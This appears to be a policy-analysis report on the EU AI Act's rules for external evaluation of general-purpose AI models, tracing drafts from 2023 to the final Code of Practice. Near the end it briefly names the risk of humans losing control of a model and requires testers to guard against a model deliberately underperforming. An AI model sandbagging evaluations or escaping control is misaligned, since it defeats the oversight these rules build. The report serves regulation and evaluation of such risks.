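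The legal scholar Philipp Hacker summarised the outcome on 9 December. Providers of models with systemic risk would have to evaluate them with state-of-the-art protocols, "conduct and document adversarial testing", secure the models and their infrastructure, and report their energy consumption. Hacker (2023) found this "fairly comprehensive and good", but thought the threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOPs was too high because, to his knowledge, only GPT-4, potentially Google's Gemini and perhaps one or two others exceeded it. His summary, which was unofficial and written before lawyers had finished the text, does not specify who must carry out the testing.

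Parliament could be fairly satisfied. It had kept binding duties for foundation models in the law, though three large governments had explicitly opposed them. It had restored adversarial testing as a duty, and the computing threshold was a tenth of the one in the presidency's November text. Hacker's list also included energy reporting, which the presidency had suggested only as a possible addition to the codes of practice. In return, Parliament accepted that providers of most foundation models would have only light duties and that codes of practice would fill in much of the detail.

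The law would now regulate models as well as applications, which France, Germany and Italy had opposed. They did get codes as a way to show compliance, but in a weaker form than the self-regulation they had asked for. Their request for "no sanctions at first" was also partly met. The November text had provisionally delayed fines by a year, and under the final Act, providers' duties start in August 2025 but the Commission can fine them for breaches only from a year later.

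*Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* attributes much of the agreement's substance to Parliament and its structure to the Council, and says the Commission and the Spanish presidency guided the result. The outcome on outside assessment favoured the Commission most, since it kept the power to investigate models and bring in experts, while providers avoided any duty to hire experts themselves.

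### When "external" became "internal or external"

The wording on outside assessment changed as follows. For the November drafts, the non-paper and the December agreement, the wording comes from reports about them rather than the texts themselves.

| Date | Text | Words on assessment | Who must be assessed? | By whom? | Compulsory? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 June | Parliament's Article 28b | "such as with the involvement of independent experts" | All foundation models | Experts of the provider's choice | No |
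| 17 October | Presidency paper (Council of the EU) | "regular external red-teaming through vetted red-testers" | Very capable models and systems used at scale | Outsiders vetted by the AI Office | Yes |
| 17 October | The same paper | "carried out through independent auditors/researchers" | Very capable models, on transparency duties | Auditors working for the AI Office | Unclear |
| 5 November | Presidency draft on duties (Taylor Wessing) | "auditing obligations" | The most powerful models | Not reported | Apparently, but perhaps not by outsiders |
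| 7 November | Presidency draft on supervision (Akin) | "internal or qualified external red teams" | High-impact models | In-house or outside testers | Testing yes, outsiders no |
| 18 November | Non-paper (Inquirer Technology) | "could check the application of model cards" | Developers' model cards | A governance body | No |
| 28 November | Presidency text (Council of the EU) | "(internal and/or external) adversarial testing" | All general-purpose models, where applicable | In-house or outside testers | No, only a description of any testing |
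| 28 November | The same text | "may decide to appoint independent experts" | Models the Commission investigates | Experts appointed by the Commission | Optional for the Commission; providers must give access |
| 9 December | Provisional agreement (Hacker) | "conduct and document adversarial testing" | Models with systemic risk | Not specified | Testing yes, outsiders no |

The outside-only requirement was therefore dropped between 17 October and 7 November, before the meeting of 9 November and the non-paper. Akin's note and the unsigned summary agree on this, but both may rely on the same press report, which would make them little more than one source. The official text of 28 November makes their account more credible because it contains almost the same wording. The main uncertainty is what the "auditing obligations" of 5 November were. If they meant yearly visits by an independent auditor,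 for example, then a different form of compulsory outside check lasted a little longer.

The dates don't entirely rule out that the three governments played a part. On 17 October the presidency had asked all member states for early feedback on its ideas, and Agence Europe wrote that France, Germany and Italy had already distanced themselves from the Spanish approach in the weeks before their paper. They or other governments may have objected privately to compulsory outside testers. The presidency's note of 28 November refers only to "most recent feedback from the delegations", without naming any government or subject.

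The non-paper may still have done other damage. The presidency's early November draft included adversarial testing for the top tier and a register of vetted testers, but its text three weeks later had neither. Parliament got the testing requirement restored in December, but it was poorly placed to demand outside testers as well because its own Article 28b had never required them.

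## What outside checks does the AI Act itself contain?

The final AI Act does not require providers of GPAI models to hire an outside assessor. Providers must evaluate models in the systemic-risk tier, but can use their own staff. The European Commission can insist on examining a model and can appoint independent experts to do it, but is not required to do either.

### Which models count?

Article 51 puts a model in the upper tier if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities once its training has used more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOPs in total (European Commission, *Article 51*, online edition of the Act).

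By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would therefore take about 6 × (2 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × 10<sup>13</sup> = 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, just over the Act's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>.

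A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will (Hannes Snellman, *Art. 52 AI Act*). It can contest the presumption by showing, from the model's capabilities, that the model poses no systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using the criteria in Annex XIII. One criterion is whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU, a figure already in the Council's text of November 2023. The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, a form of secondary law that Parliament or the Council can block.

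The Act's broad definition of systemic risk covers significant effects on the EU market that result from a model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Samuel Carey's *Regulating Uncertainty* (2025) argues that the Act institutionalises uncertainty about this concept instead of resolving it. This uncertainty is a practical problem for any outside assessor, since neither Article 51 nor the definition sets an acceptable level of risk.

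### What the provider must do

Providers in the upper tier have four extra duties under Article 55(1), which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces in full. They must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

Under point (a), the evaluation must follow "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The provider must also conduct and document adversarial testing to find and mitigate systemic risks. Point (b) covers possible systemic risks at EU level from the model's development, release or use, including the sources of those risks.

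Neither point specifies who must do the work. A company could meet point (a) with a red team made up entirely of its own employees, provided the team used good protocols and kept records. "State of the art" describes only protocols and tools here, so an industry practice of outside testing would carry less legal weight than it would have under Parliament's 2023 text. That practice might still matter if a recognised protocol came to require an independent tester.

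*Recital 114* of the Act mentions outside testing. It states that the law should require providers to evaluate their models, in particular before first release, including through adversarial testing, "also, as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing".

The recital most naturally means that the provider may choose between internal and external testing. A stricter reading relies on the words "as appropriate". If a company had nobody on its staff who could judge whether a model helps people make pathogens, only external testing would be appropriate for that risk. This is a reasonable argument about good testing, but Article 55 doesn't contain an independence requirement that the recital could help interpret. Companies and campaigners later disagreed about whether the Code of Practice could demand more than the recital does.

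Annex XI, which lists what providers must put in their technical documentation, also requires those in the upper tier to describe, "where applicable", their measures for "internal and/or external adversarial testing". The wording is almost the same as in the Council's text of November 2023. A provider that has used only its own testers need only describe that internal testing. Providers do not have to publish this documentation or submit it routinely, but they must give it to the AI Office on request.

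Article 54 comes closest to requiring an outside check. It applies to companies based outside the EU, which must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before releasing a GPAI model there. The representative must verify that the documentation exists and that the company has met its duties. If the representative has reason to think that the company is breaking the rules, it must end the arrangement and tell the AI Office why. But the definition of a representative in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, requires only a person or company in the EU with a written mandate from the provider, so a subsidiary would qualify. Article 54 also gives the representative no right to test the model.

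The Act requires an outside assessment for certain high-risk AI systems, which need a certificate from a notified body. It defines conformity assessment as showing that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, so the procedure does not extend to GPAI models.

### From a warning to a fine

The Commission alone supervises providers of GPAI models, through its AI Office. Its powers under Articles 90 to 93 and Article 101 range from receiving a warning to imposing a fine.

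Under Article 90, the scientific panel, a body of 60 independent experts, can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the upper tier. The panel must give its reasons and describe the facts. The Commission may then use its powers but does not have to. The panel had only recently held its first meeting when enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The AI Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on a GPAI model and want to complain about its provider.

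Article 91 lets the Commission demand a provider's technical documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The scientific panel can ask the Commission to make such a request if the panel needs the information for its own work.

The Commission can examine the model itself under Article 92. The European Commission's *Article 92* gives two grounds:

- It wants to check whether a provider is complying, and the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient.
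- It wants to investigate systemic risks at EU level, "in particular" after a qualified alert.

The first ground covers any GPAI model, while the second covers only models with systemic risk. The words "in particular" mean that the Commission can investigate a risk without an alert. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It may then use its own staff or appoint independent experts. It can request access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means. The request must state the legal basis, the reasons, the deadline and the possible fines. Before requesting access, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal tests and safeguards.

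Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to mitigate a systemic risk if an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about it. It can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the provider offers commitments during a structured dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

A company that refuses one of these requests risks a fine. Article 101 sets the ceiling at 3 per cent of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that would be €600 million. The Commission can impose the fine if it finds that a provider intentionally or negligently breached its duties, gave false or incomplete information, ignored a measure under Article 93 or refused access to a model. A provider can therefore be fined for refusing access even if the model turns out to be harmless.

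### How an evaluation would work

The European Commission set out the practical rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), dated 20 July. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The Commission's power to fine providers had taken effect eight days earlier.

When the Commission orders access, its decision must specify the technical means, components, conditions and deadline. Access can extend to source code, hosting infrastructure and the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). Evaluators may also inspect and change the system's internal state while they interact with the model. The decision can cover every level of access the provider gives its own employees, and potentially more.

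This goes well beyond the API access in the presidency's draft of November 2023, and it would satisfy the scholars who consider plain queries insufficient. But it is an upper limit, because the access must be appropriate to the aims of the evaluation. If the Commission only wanted to know how often a chatbot gives dangerous answers, it might struggle to justify demanding the weights.

The provider must not impose technical or other constraints that materially impede the evaluation. A cap on queries per hour could be such a constraint, and the decision can set minimum speeds and volumes to prevent this. The European Commission can also require the provider to switch off any logging that could track the evaluators' access, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Without this rule, a provider could read the test questions in its logs and adjust the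 model to answer them correctly.

The regulation gives the Commission three ways to find experts. It can publish a call for expressions of interest, and may build a standing list from the replies. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly or use a procedure under the EU's general financial rules. The standing list resembles the register of vetted testers that Spain proposed in October 2023, except that the Commission would choose from it instead of the company.

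Experts must be independent of every provider of AI systems or GPAI models, including the competitors of the company under evaluation. To judge this, the Commission must consider:

- shared ownership, governance, management, staff or resources;
- previous appointments as an evaluator for the Commission;
- contracts with the provider concerned, or with any other provider, over at least the 12 months before the evaluation.

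The 12-month rule does not automatically disqualify an evaluator. If a testing firm did paid red-teaming for OpenAI in January and the Commission wanted it to evaluate a Google model in October, the Commission would have to consider that contract but could still decide that the firm was independent enough. A strict ban would be simpler, but it might exclude many of the most experienced evaluators, who get much of their experience by working for the companies.

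Experts must declare their interests, protect confidential information and stay independent throughout the appointment. A provider that thinks an expert fails the criteria can submit "reasoned observations" but cannot veto the appointment. The Commission may end the appointment in response only if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert fails the criteria. It may also end the appointment if the expert's circumstances change in a way that casts serious doubt on their independence, or if the expert fails to keep information secure.

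In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before opening formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission must also find prima facie (at first sight) that the provider has broken the rules, but it does not have to complete an evaluation first. A provider might dispute this power in court, because the regulation that grants it is based on Articles 92 and 101, and neither mentions interim measures.

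Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The provider can see the documents mentioned in the findings, with confidential passages blacked out. The Commission generally has five years from the breach to impose the fine, and a request for access to a model restarts the five-year period.

### Inspection or audit?

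The four questions about outside checks, with a fifth on timing, show how much depends on who starts the process.

| Question | Outside testing that a provider arranges under Article 55 | Evaluation that the Commission orders under Article 92 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who chooses the outsider? | The provider, if it wants one | The Commission |
| Who pays? | Normally the provider | Not specified, but presumably the Commission |
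| What may the outsider see? | Whatever the two sides agree | Whatever the Commission's decision covers, up to employee-level access or beyond |
| Who receives the result? | The provider, which must document adversarial testing | The Commission |
| When does it happen? | When the provider decides | When the Commission has grounds and chooses to act |

The Commission's evaluation is stronger than the usual private audit because the company cannot pick a lenient examiner or limit access through a narrow contract. But it is still an inspection by a regulator, even when outside experts carry it out for the Commission.

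Routine audits, such as those of company accounts, take place on a schedule whether or not anybody suspects a problem. Article 92 sets no schedule, and the Commission could comply with it without ever evaluating a model. A company might wrongly believe that its model cannot help anyone make a pathogen. If its documents looked complete, nobody complained and the scientific panel sent no alert, the Commission would have little reason to evaluate the model. An auditor who tested every new model might catch the mistake.

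An auditor could examine a model before the company released it, whereas the Commission would normally do so afterwards. This is because the Act, in Osborne Clarke's copy of the text, does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market.

The Commission's powers also differ in scope from the kind of audit that Brundage and colleagues propose, which would include governance records and interviews with staff. Articles 91 and 92 cover documents, information and the model, but do not mention interviews. The Commission can also limit an evaluation to a single question, such as whether a model's safeguards against hacking work, without judging the company as a whole. Neither Article 92 nor the implementing regulation requires the Commission to publish the result.

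The threat of an evaluation may still make companies test their own models more carefully. The size of this effect will depend on how often the Commission uses the power.

### What the Code of Practice can and cannot do

The articles do not specify who does the testing, so any firmer commitment to outside evaluation has to come from the Code of Practice. Under Article 56, the AI Office must encourage and facilitate such codes, which should cover at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55.

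Under Article 55(2), a provider may rely on a code "to demonstrate compliance" until a harmonised standard is published. Harmonised standards are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Following one has a stronger effect than following a code, because it gives the provider a presumption of conformity for the duties the standard covers. The authorities must then assume that the provider complies with those duties unless they can show otherwise.

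The Code does not have this effect. Recital 41 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, confirms that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". A signatory that keeps its promises has good evidence of compliance, but the Commission could in principle still find that it has breached Article 55.

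Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider for breaching the Act, but breaking a commitment under the Code is not automatically a breach. To fine a signatory for skipping an outside evaluation it had promised, the Commission would have to show that the signatory's testing or risk assessment fell short of Article 55. The broken commitment would help to show this. The Commission must also take a provider's commitments under the Code into account when it sets the amount of a fine.

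A provider that neither follows an approved code nor complies with a harmonised standard must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. So a company that refuses to sign the Code may test entirely in-house, but it has to persuade the Commission that this is adequate. It must show that its evaluation reflects the state of the art and that it has dealt with the systemic risks; pointing out that Article 55 never mentions outsiders is not enough. The Commission will probably compare the company's approach with the Code, which gives the Code some influence over companies that have not signed.

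### Did the 2026 amendments change any of this?

The Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and mostly concerns high-risk AI systems. It did not change Articles 51, 55, 90 to 93 or 101, or Annex XI.

The amending act changed Article 56(6). The Commission could previously approve a code by an implementing act and give it general validity across the EU. It now assesses whether a code is adequate, taking "utmost account" of the AI Board's opinion, and publishes the assessment. Article 55(2) still refers to providers that do not adhere to an "approved" code, although the approval procedure no longer exists. According to recital 41 of the amending act, providers should be able to rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate. The recital cites Article 54(2), which deals with authorised representatives, apparently in error for Article 55(2). The legislators could have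 fixed the wording of Article 55(2), but a court would probably read "approved" as "assessed as adequate".

The European Parliament and Council also promised the AI Office adequate resources for enforcement, subject to the normal EU budget procedure. This could affect how many models it can evaluate. At the same time, they postponed the requirements for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type. One reason was that technical standards and national arrangements for conformity assessment were late.

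The amendments introduce outside auditors, but only for AI systems such as chatbots. Under the new Article 75a, the AI Office may appoint "independent external experts and auditors" to help it supervise certain systems, including most of those that a company builds on its own GPAI model. The AI Office can also enter the company's premises in the EU, question staff and, if it finds a breach, recover its costs from the company. To examine the underlying model, it would still have to rely on Article 92.

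## How did the outside-evaluation duty change between drafts of the Code of Practice?

The first draft of the Code of Practice, from November 2024, called for outside testing before a model's release but barely defined it. A month later, the drafters limited the duty to some of a model's risks. In March 2025 they made outside assessment the default for all the risks a provider had identified, with exemptions for models no more dangerous than existing ones. The final Code of July 2025 kept a similar exemption but moved the duty into an appendix and narrowed it to testing the model itself.

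### How the Code was written

The Commission appointed thirteen experts to write the Code (Euronews, 2025). They served as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups, on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and governance. One of them, Rishi Bommasani, had co-led the Stanford assessment of foundation model providers in 2023. The governance group, chaired by former MEP Marietje Schaake, was responsible for outside assessment.

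Around 1,000 participants from companies, universities and civil society formed a plenary and could comment in surveys and attend working group meetings. The chairs held separate workshops for model providers and met representatives of the member states and Parliament. The opening consultation drew 427 submissions, and the surveys on the first two drafts drew 354 and 336, according to *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025).

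The chairs published the first draft on 14 November 2024 and asked for comments by 28 November. The second draft followed on 19 December (European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024)), with comments due by 15 January. The chairs warned that some passages might be unchanged only because they had not yet revised them, so differences between drafts may not always show what the chairs intended.

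The chairs could not give the Code its legal role. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the member states and the Commission had to assess whether the Code was adequate after it was published. The Commission and the AI Board approved it in August 2025, according to EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice*.

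### November 2024: a broad but vague duty

Measure 17.1 of the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) would have signatories "ensure sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for example by "the AI Office and appropriate third-party evaluators".

In Parliament's Article 28b, the words "such as" had made the use of experts optional. In this draft, they only introduced examples of who might do the testing, so a provider could choose someone other than the AI Office but apparently still had to use an outside tester. However, the parent measure called for outside assessment "as appropriate, especially for high severity tiers". The draft did not define "appropriate" or "sufficient", so a provider could have argued that a less dangerous model needed little or no outside testing.

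The Decoder's *EU AI office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft* overstated the AI Office's role by reporting that both the Office and third parties were to carry out tests. But it correctly stated that the proposal went further than Recital 114 of the Act, which also allows internal testing.

The chairs left much of the difficult detail open. They asked when outside assessment before release would be appropriate and when it might be "counterproductive or unnecessary". They also asked who would count as a suitable evaluator, given the "current immaturity of the industry", and how much access evaluators should get.

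### December 2024: outside assessment for some risks

Oliver, Peukert and colleagues (2024), in *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, answered the first question with a two-part test. Under Measure 16.1, a provider would need outside assessors for a particular systemic risk if either of the following applied:

- it could not provide sufficient evidence that the model posed no additional risk beyond models already on the EU market;
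- it lacked the expertise or information to assess the risk properly itself, for example because the assessment required sensitive national security information.

If a new model were much better than its predecessors at hacking but no better at helping someone make a pathogen, the provider would need outsiders to assess the hacking risk. The provider could assess the pathogen risk itself if it had the expertise.

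A provider could also rely on its own assessment if it could not find a qualified assessor after a "good faith effort". It would explain why in its Model Report, which sets out the model's risks and safeguards for the AI Office.

The chairs explained that some stakeholders wanted stricter requirements, while others wanted outside assessment to be entirely voluntary. Providers in particular worried that there were too few evaluators, that the work might be unnecessary and onerous, and that the measure could become a de facto pre-approval system. The chairs replied that the Model Report was due only at release and that a provider could release a model even if it disagreed with its assessors, as long as it took their findings into account and recorded any disagreement.

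The draft set firmer working conditions for evaluators. They would get sufficient access, information, time and resources, and could report their results independently. The provider could not retaliate, for instance by restricting their access to the model. It also could not retain their experiments, a ban that would make it harder to train the model to pass the tests.

### March 2025: outside assessment by default

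The third draft made the duty a separate commitment, II.11. Signatories would commit to "obtaining independent external systemic risk assessments, including model evaluations" before release. Measure II.11.1 in the full text (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*) extended this to every systemic risk the provider had identified. The company in the hacking example would also need outsiders to assess the pathogen risk.

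The draft exempted "safely derived" models, roughly those that a provider develops from a model it has already shown to be safe. It also exempted models that were at least as safe as a reference model, which had to meet four conditions:

- It was already on the market.
- It had gone through the Code's risk management process and met the relevant signatory's criteria for acceptable risk, or had been on the market before 2 May 2025.
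- Nobody had shown it to have material safety or security flaws.
- The provider had sufficient insight into its design, capabilities and safeguards. The draft assumed this for the provider's own models and for fully open-source ones.

To qualify for the exemption, a new model could not add capabilities, score higher on the relevant tests or create new risk scenarios compared with the reference model. The provider made this comparison itself, and an old enough reference model might never have had an outside assessment. This weakened the duty, but a company releasing a substantially more capable model would have struggled to use the exemption.

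The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, welcomed changes that made it harder for providers to "self-exclude from independent external assessment". But it thought the Code's safeguards as a whole had weakened considerably since the first draft.

The chairs also made concessions on outside assessment. Because stakeholders still doubted that there were enough evaluators, the chairs delayed the duty until 2 November 2025, three months after the Act's duties for GPAI providers began. A provider could reject an evaluator who would not protect its trade secrets, even if that left it with no evaluator. The chairs stressed that the AI Office would not necessarily have a role in assessments before release, since providers could choose their assessors.

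The December draft had separately required a provider to bring in outside evaluators if it lacked the expertise for a full assessment. That requirement also disappeared, although a provider now needed qualified staff to compare its model with the reference model.

If a provider found no suitable assessor, it had to count the missing assessment as a source of additional risk and uncertainty when deciding whether the model was safe enough. The December draft had required only an explanation. The later draft suggested searching early and, for example, keeping a public call open for at least two weeks.

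The terms of access became much more specific and moved to Measure II.4.11, which covered both internal and external evaluation teams. Where necessary, evaluators could fine-tune the model, read its chain of thought (the reasoning it generates before answering) and test it without safeguards. They might also get white-box access, but the provider would give "the lowest level of access sufficient" for rigorous work. The chairs suggested that 20 business days would usually be enough time.

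### Who counted as independent?

The March draft weakened the criteria for independence. The December draft required assessors to have "sufficient levels of independence from the provider", with contractual guarantees of impartiality and a conflict-of-interest policy. Assessors recognised by the AI Office did not have to meet these criteria separately. In the March draft, Measure II.11.1 still used the word "independent", but its list of qualifications covered only expertise and information security. The chairs' summary of changes did not mention the change.

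Providers would have had to report an assessor's qualifications, access and resources, and justify their choice of assessor. The reporting rules did not require them to disclose who had paid the assessor or whether they had worked with the assessor before. A testing firm that earned most of its income from one company could therefore have qualified, and the AI Office might not have learned about the relationship from the Model Report.

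Research from the same period suggests that evaluators would seldom have disclosed such ties voluntarily. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on advanced models from 0 to 2 for how thoroughly they covered each of nine aspects. The average score for "integrity", which included how the evaluators were selected and paid, was 0.15, because 17 of the 20 reports contained nothing on it. Reports from the UK AI Security Institute and METR, a non-profit that evaluates models, were among those that scored 0. Many of the 20 reports came from developers describing their own models, so the average does not reflect outside evaluators alone.

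Staufer and colleagues also reviewed 21 governance frameworks and concluded that most lacked guidance on rigorous reporting. They wanted evaluation reports to disclose funding sources and incentives, which the March draft did not require. Anka Reuel, a co-author, was a vice-chair of the working group on outside assessment, so at least one of the Code's drafters knew about the problem.

### Testing after release

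The rules on research after release were less contentious. The first draft asked signatories to "enable meaningful independent testing", which could include providing access and resources. Few respondents objected, and in December the chairs added a safe harbour, a promise not to punish researchers who follow agreed rules. Providers of closed models would also give researchers "secure and non-restrictive access". One suggested performance indicator was that researchers get access within 30 days of a request and can publish after 60 days' notice.

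In the March draft, the chairs dropped the word "non-restrictive" after complaints and clarified that access through an API was enough. Providers could set criteria for applicants. But the new Measure II.11.2 offered researchers free API credits and access to versions without certain safeguards, which the December draft had not specified. Publication could normally be delayed no more than 30 days after the researcher notified the provider. Providers could also comply by fully open-sourcing the model.

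### What happened to audits?

The drafts also included reviews that were closer to an audit. In November, the chairs mentioned independent review of a provider's safety framework and its report on each model. In December, they encouraged providers to arrange such reviews and proposed a positive assessment from an "external auditor" as a possible performance indicator.

The March draft dropped the performance indicators, partly because some stakeholders had mistaken them for requirements. It also dropped the separate check on whether a company had followed its framework, after providers complained about paperwork. It still mentioned third-party auditors in a measure on allocating responsibility within a company, but only "where available".

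The requirement for outside checks of a company's security changed in the same way. The December draft required "frequent security reviews by an accredited third party". The March draft instead set a security goal and listed regular independent reviews as one example of how to meet it.

### July 2025: into an appendix

The final text, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), no longer has a separate commitment on outside evaluation, which it covers instead in Appendix 3.5 of the Safety and Security chapter. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the appendix still requires signatories to use independent external evaluators unless their model is similarly safe to one already shown to comply or they cannot appoint a qualified evaluator.

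Moving the duty to an appendix made it less prominent but not optional. The narrower wording matters more, because the March draft called for outside "systemic risk assessments, including model evaluations", whereas Appendix 3.5 covers only model evaluations. Under the final Code, an outside evaluator can test whether a model would help criminals, but the provider does not have to seek a view on the rest of its reasoning, such as its estimate of how likely criminals are to misuse the model, which an assessor under the March draft might have questioned. The final chapter, unlike the second and third drafts, has no notes explaining the changes, so the chairs' reasons for narrowing the duty are unclear.

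| | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is outside assessment required before release? | Yes, "sufficient independent expert testing", but only "as appropriate" | Yes, for "a subset of the systemic risks" | Yes, for "all systemic risks identified", from 2 November 2025 | Yes, but only model evaluations |
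| Who may do it? | The AI Office or "appropriate third-party evaluators", as examples | The AI Office, or others that it recognises or that meet criteria including independence | Assessors that the AI Office recognises or that meet criteria on expertise and security | Qualified "independent external evaluators" |
| What must the provider give them? | Left as an open question | "Sufficient model access", information, time and resources | Detailed terms, up to white-box access where necessary | Adequate access, information, time and resources |
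| What follows after release? | "Meaningful independent testing", as appropriate | Exploratory assessment and a safe harbour | API access, free research credits and a safe harbour | Free access for outside evaluators as part of monitoring |
| What are the exceptions? | Not defined | No additional risk and enough in-house expertise; no qualified assessor found | Safely derived or similarly safe model; no qualified assessor found | Similarly safe or safer model; no qualified evaluator found |

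### Did model providers have privileged access?

In April 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, accused technology companies of using "structural advantages" in the drafting to weaken the rules on advanced AI. Euronews reported that their investigation drew on interviews and lobbying papers. Corporate Europe Observatory concludes in *Coded for Privileged Access* that the companies succeeded. The European Writers' Council, which took part in the process, supported the complaint in *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025).

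The chairs disclosed the separate workshops with providers in the drafts. For the last round, they also planned workshops for civil society and for companies that build on the models, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*. Meeting providers separately was practical, since a voluntary code has little effect if no provider signs it. But the workshops still gave providers direct contact with the drafters that most of the 1,000 participants did not have.

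In the drafts, the chairs described themselves as independent experts without financial interests who were trying to make the process "as transparent and accessible to stakeholders as possible". When the final version came out, Dawn reported that EU officials denied that industry pressure had weakened the Code. Their denial did not address whether companies had enjoyed better access.

The drafts partly support the campaigners' claim that companies influenced the outside-assessment duty. The chairs openly attributed several of the December limits to providers' concerns, and the trade-secret clause in March also favoured providers. But in March the chairs also extended the duty to all identified risks, while stakeholders were still objecting that there were too few evaluators. The companies therefore had some influence, but it was limited, and the drafts do not show whether it came from the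 workshops or from written comments that anyone in the plenary could have made.

Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that other participants praised the process as inclusive but found its speed and technical difficulty a barrier. A small campaign group could submit comments on the same terms as Google, but would have had trouble finding someone to analyse a long technical draft over Christmas.

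In March 2025 a group of MEPs also told the Commission that the draft Code was "completely reinterpreting and narrowing" the law they had agreed, according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025). IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* reported that when the final text appeared in July, MEPs including Benifei, Parliament's former co-negotiator, accused the Commission of allowing last-minute cuts to public transparency and weaker provisions on risk. But Benifei said that "model providers obtained important concessions, so there's no excuse not to uphold the Code."

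## What does the final Code require, and when may a company skip it?

A company that has signed the Code's Safety and Security chapter must have outsiders test each new top-tier model before release and let outsiders keep testing it afterwards. It can skip the pre-release tests if the model is no more dangerous than one already assessed, or if the company searches for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The company itself decides whether either exception applies, and must then justify its decision to the AI Office.

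### Who may do the testing?

Before release, a signatory draws up a list of the systemic risks its model could pose. The list always includes four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; humans losing control of the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of what people believe or do. The company must evaluate the model for each risk on the list. Appendix 3.5 of the chapter by Samwald and colleagues also requires "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" to do so. Because this requirement applies to each risk separately, a firm with expertise only in hacking can't evaluate the model for risks involving pathogens.

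An evaluator is adequately qualified if it:

- has significant expertise in the risk, and skill and experience in evaluating models;
- has appropriate information security;
- has agreed to protect commercial secrets, if it needs to see any.

Appendix 3.4 lists possible signs of expertise: a relevant PhD or equivalent experience, a published evaluation method that is peer-reviewed or widely used, or three years' work in the field. These are only indications, so a self-taught hacker with a good record could qualify.

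Under the Code's glossary, an independent evaluator must have "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the signatory, its subsidiaries or its associates. It must also be free from the signatory's control when it reaches its conclusions, with contractual safeguards and a suitable conflict-of-interest policy.

The glossary doesn't specify how much money from one client makes an evaluator dependent. A firm that earns 5 per cent of its income from OpenAI would presumably count as independent and one that earns 80 per cent presumably wouldn't, but a company could argue about anything in between. As under the March draft, the AI Office may not find out that an evaluator is dependent, because independence isn't among the qualifications the company must cite to justify its choice.

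Brundage and colleagues point out that evaluators also depend on good relations with developers to get access to the next model, which may pressure them to avoid awkward findings. If that counted as "operational" dependence, hardly any evaluator would qualify as independent.

### What must evaluators get?

Appendix 3.4 sets the working conditions for a company's own evaluation teams, and Appendix 3.5 extends them to outsiders. Evaluators must get:

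- adequate access to the model, including, as appropriate, its chain of thought, its internal signals and the version with the fewest safeguards;
- information such as the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation), relevant training data and past test results, as appropriate for the risk and the method;
- enough time, with 20 business days given as an example that suits most risks and methods;
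- enough computing power, staff and engineering support, although the company may take an outside evaluator's word that it has enough staff.

Tests by outsiders must meet the same scientific standards as the company's own, and other researchers should be able to reproduce the results. Testers must try at least as hard to bring out dangerous capabilities as the expected attackers would, and they must guard against the model deliberately underperforming. They must also test the safeguards, including how well they hold up under attack.

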